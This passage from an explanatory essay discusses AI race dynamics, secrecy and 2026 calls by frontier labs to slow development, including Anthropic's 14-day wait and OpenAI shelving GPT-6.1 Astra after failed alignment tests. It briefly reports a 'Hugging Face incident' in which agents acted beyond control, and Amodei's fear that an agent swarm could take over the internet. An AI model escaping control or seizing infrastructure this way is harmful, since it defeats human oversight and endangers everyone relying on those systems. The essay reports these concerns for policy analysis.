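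His argument also depends on the Chinese government learning about secret projects through spying. American competitors and small open-weight developers probably can't spy nearly as well, so publishing a company's internal results could speed them up even if China learned nothing new. The size of that speedup is probably the main uncertainty in his proposal.

If rivals would develop the same capabilities anyway, secrecy doesn't protect much. A company can't consistently use this argument to defend a fast release and then refuse to tell the public about its unreleased models because rivals might learn from the disclosure.

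People also use the reply against slowing development itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His argument is about training and applies much less to announcements. A company that keeps training but says nothing for six months loses revenue and user feedback, but it can keep its technical lead. However, the models of hidden progress suggest that such silence can make it harder for companies to agree to slow down together.

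### Calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Quartz (2026) reports that its co-founder Jack Clark compared AI to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown that was badly coordinated or limited to one company could backfire if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles*, 2026). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't believe Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

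In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research while making laboratories more open and spreading power more widely.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its signatories wanted the option to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. He also quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. More than 1,300 people had signed by early August.

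The modest request helps explain the broad support. Mowshowitz also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. The statement may affect rivals' decisions mainly as evidence that employees at other companies also want a way to slow down. A company has more reason to hold back if it thinks others might follow.

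OpenAI's leaders became more explicit in September. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until developers have shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop the development or release of systems it couldn't make safe enough. For its Astra model, the company had added a compulsory alignment test before wider internal use.

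Amodei's call to slow down came three days after Lehane's post. He cited AI's growing role in its own development and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He did not propose to stop training. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), he asked the US government to consider antitrust waivers, because companies that agree on safety standards and limits might otherwise break competition law.

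Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also said stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

On 30 November Anthropic said it will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

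In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits come near the extra year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk. These totals are upper limits on the actual delay, because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. Anthropic calls its wait a first small step and an experiment.

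### Delays for safety and delays to avoid spurring rivals

None of these companies seems to have said that it delayed a model in 2026 to avoid speeding up its rivals. They gave other reasons, and in several cases rivals learned about the delayed model anyway.

| Decision in 2026 | What the company delayed or withheld | Main reason | What rivals still learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April | Public access | Misuse by attackers | That the capability existed, with detailed results |
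| OpenAI responds to the Hugging Face incident, July | Some training, and all use of one research model | Security and control | What its agents had managed to do |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The release | Poor results in alignment tests | That the model existed and had failed the tests |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November | The start of work on its next model | Slower development | Nothing about a new capability, since the model didn't exist yet |
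| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait, November | Use of new models in capabilities research | Slower self-improvement | Whatever it chooses to announce, since the wait doesn't cover launches |

OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022. Both companies said one reason was to avoid accelerating AI development.

A delay for safety should end when the model passes its tests or the company has fixed the problem. A delay to avoid spurring rivals should end when they have learned elsewhere that the capability is feasible, or would be starting work on it anyway. This second kind of delay also requires the company to keep its results secret. If the company in the worked example announced its results today and withheld the model for six months, a rival that needed only proof of feasibility would still gain the full 2.6 months.

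A company that pauses for safety often has good reason to announce it, because competitors can't match a pause they don't know about. The company can explain which tests a model failed and how long the pause will last without publishing the model's best scores or describing how it was trained. Independent evaluators working inside the company could confirm that the pause is real without telling competitors what the model can do.
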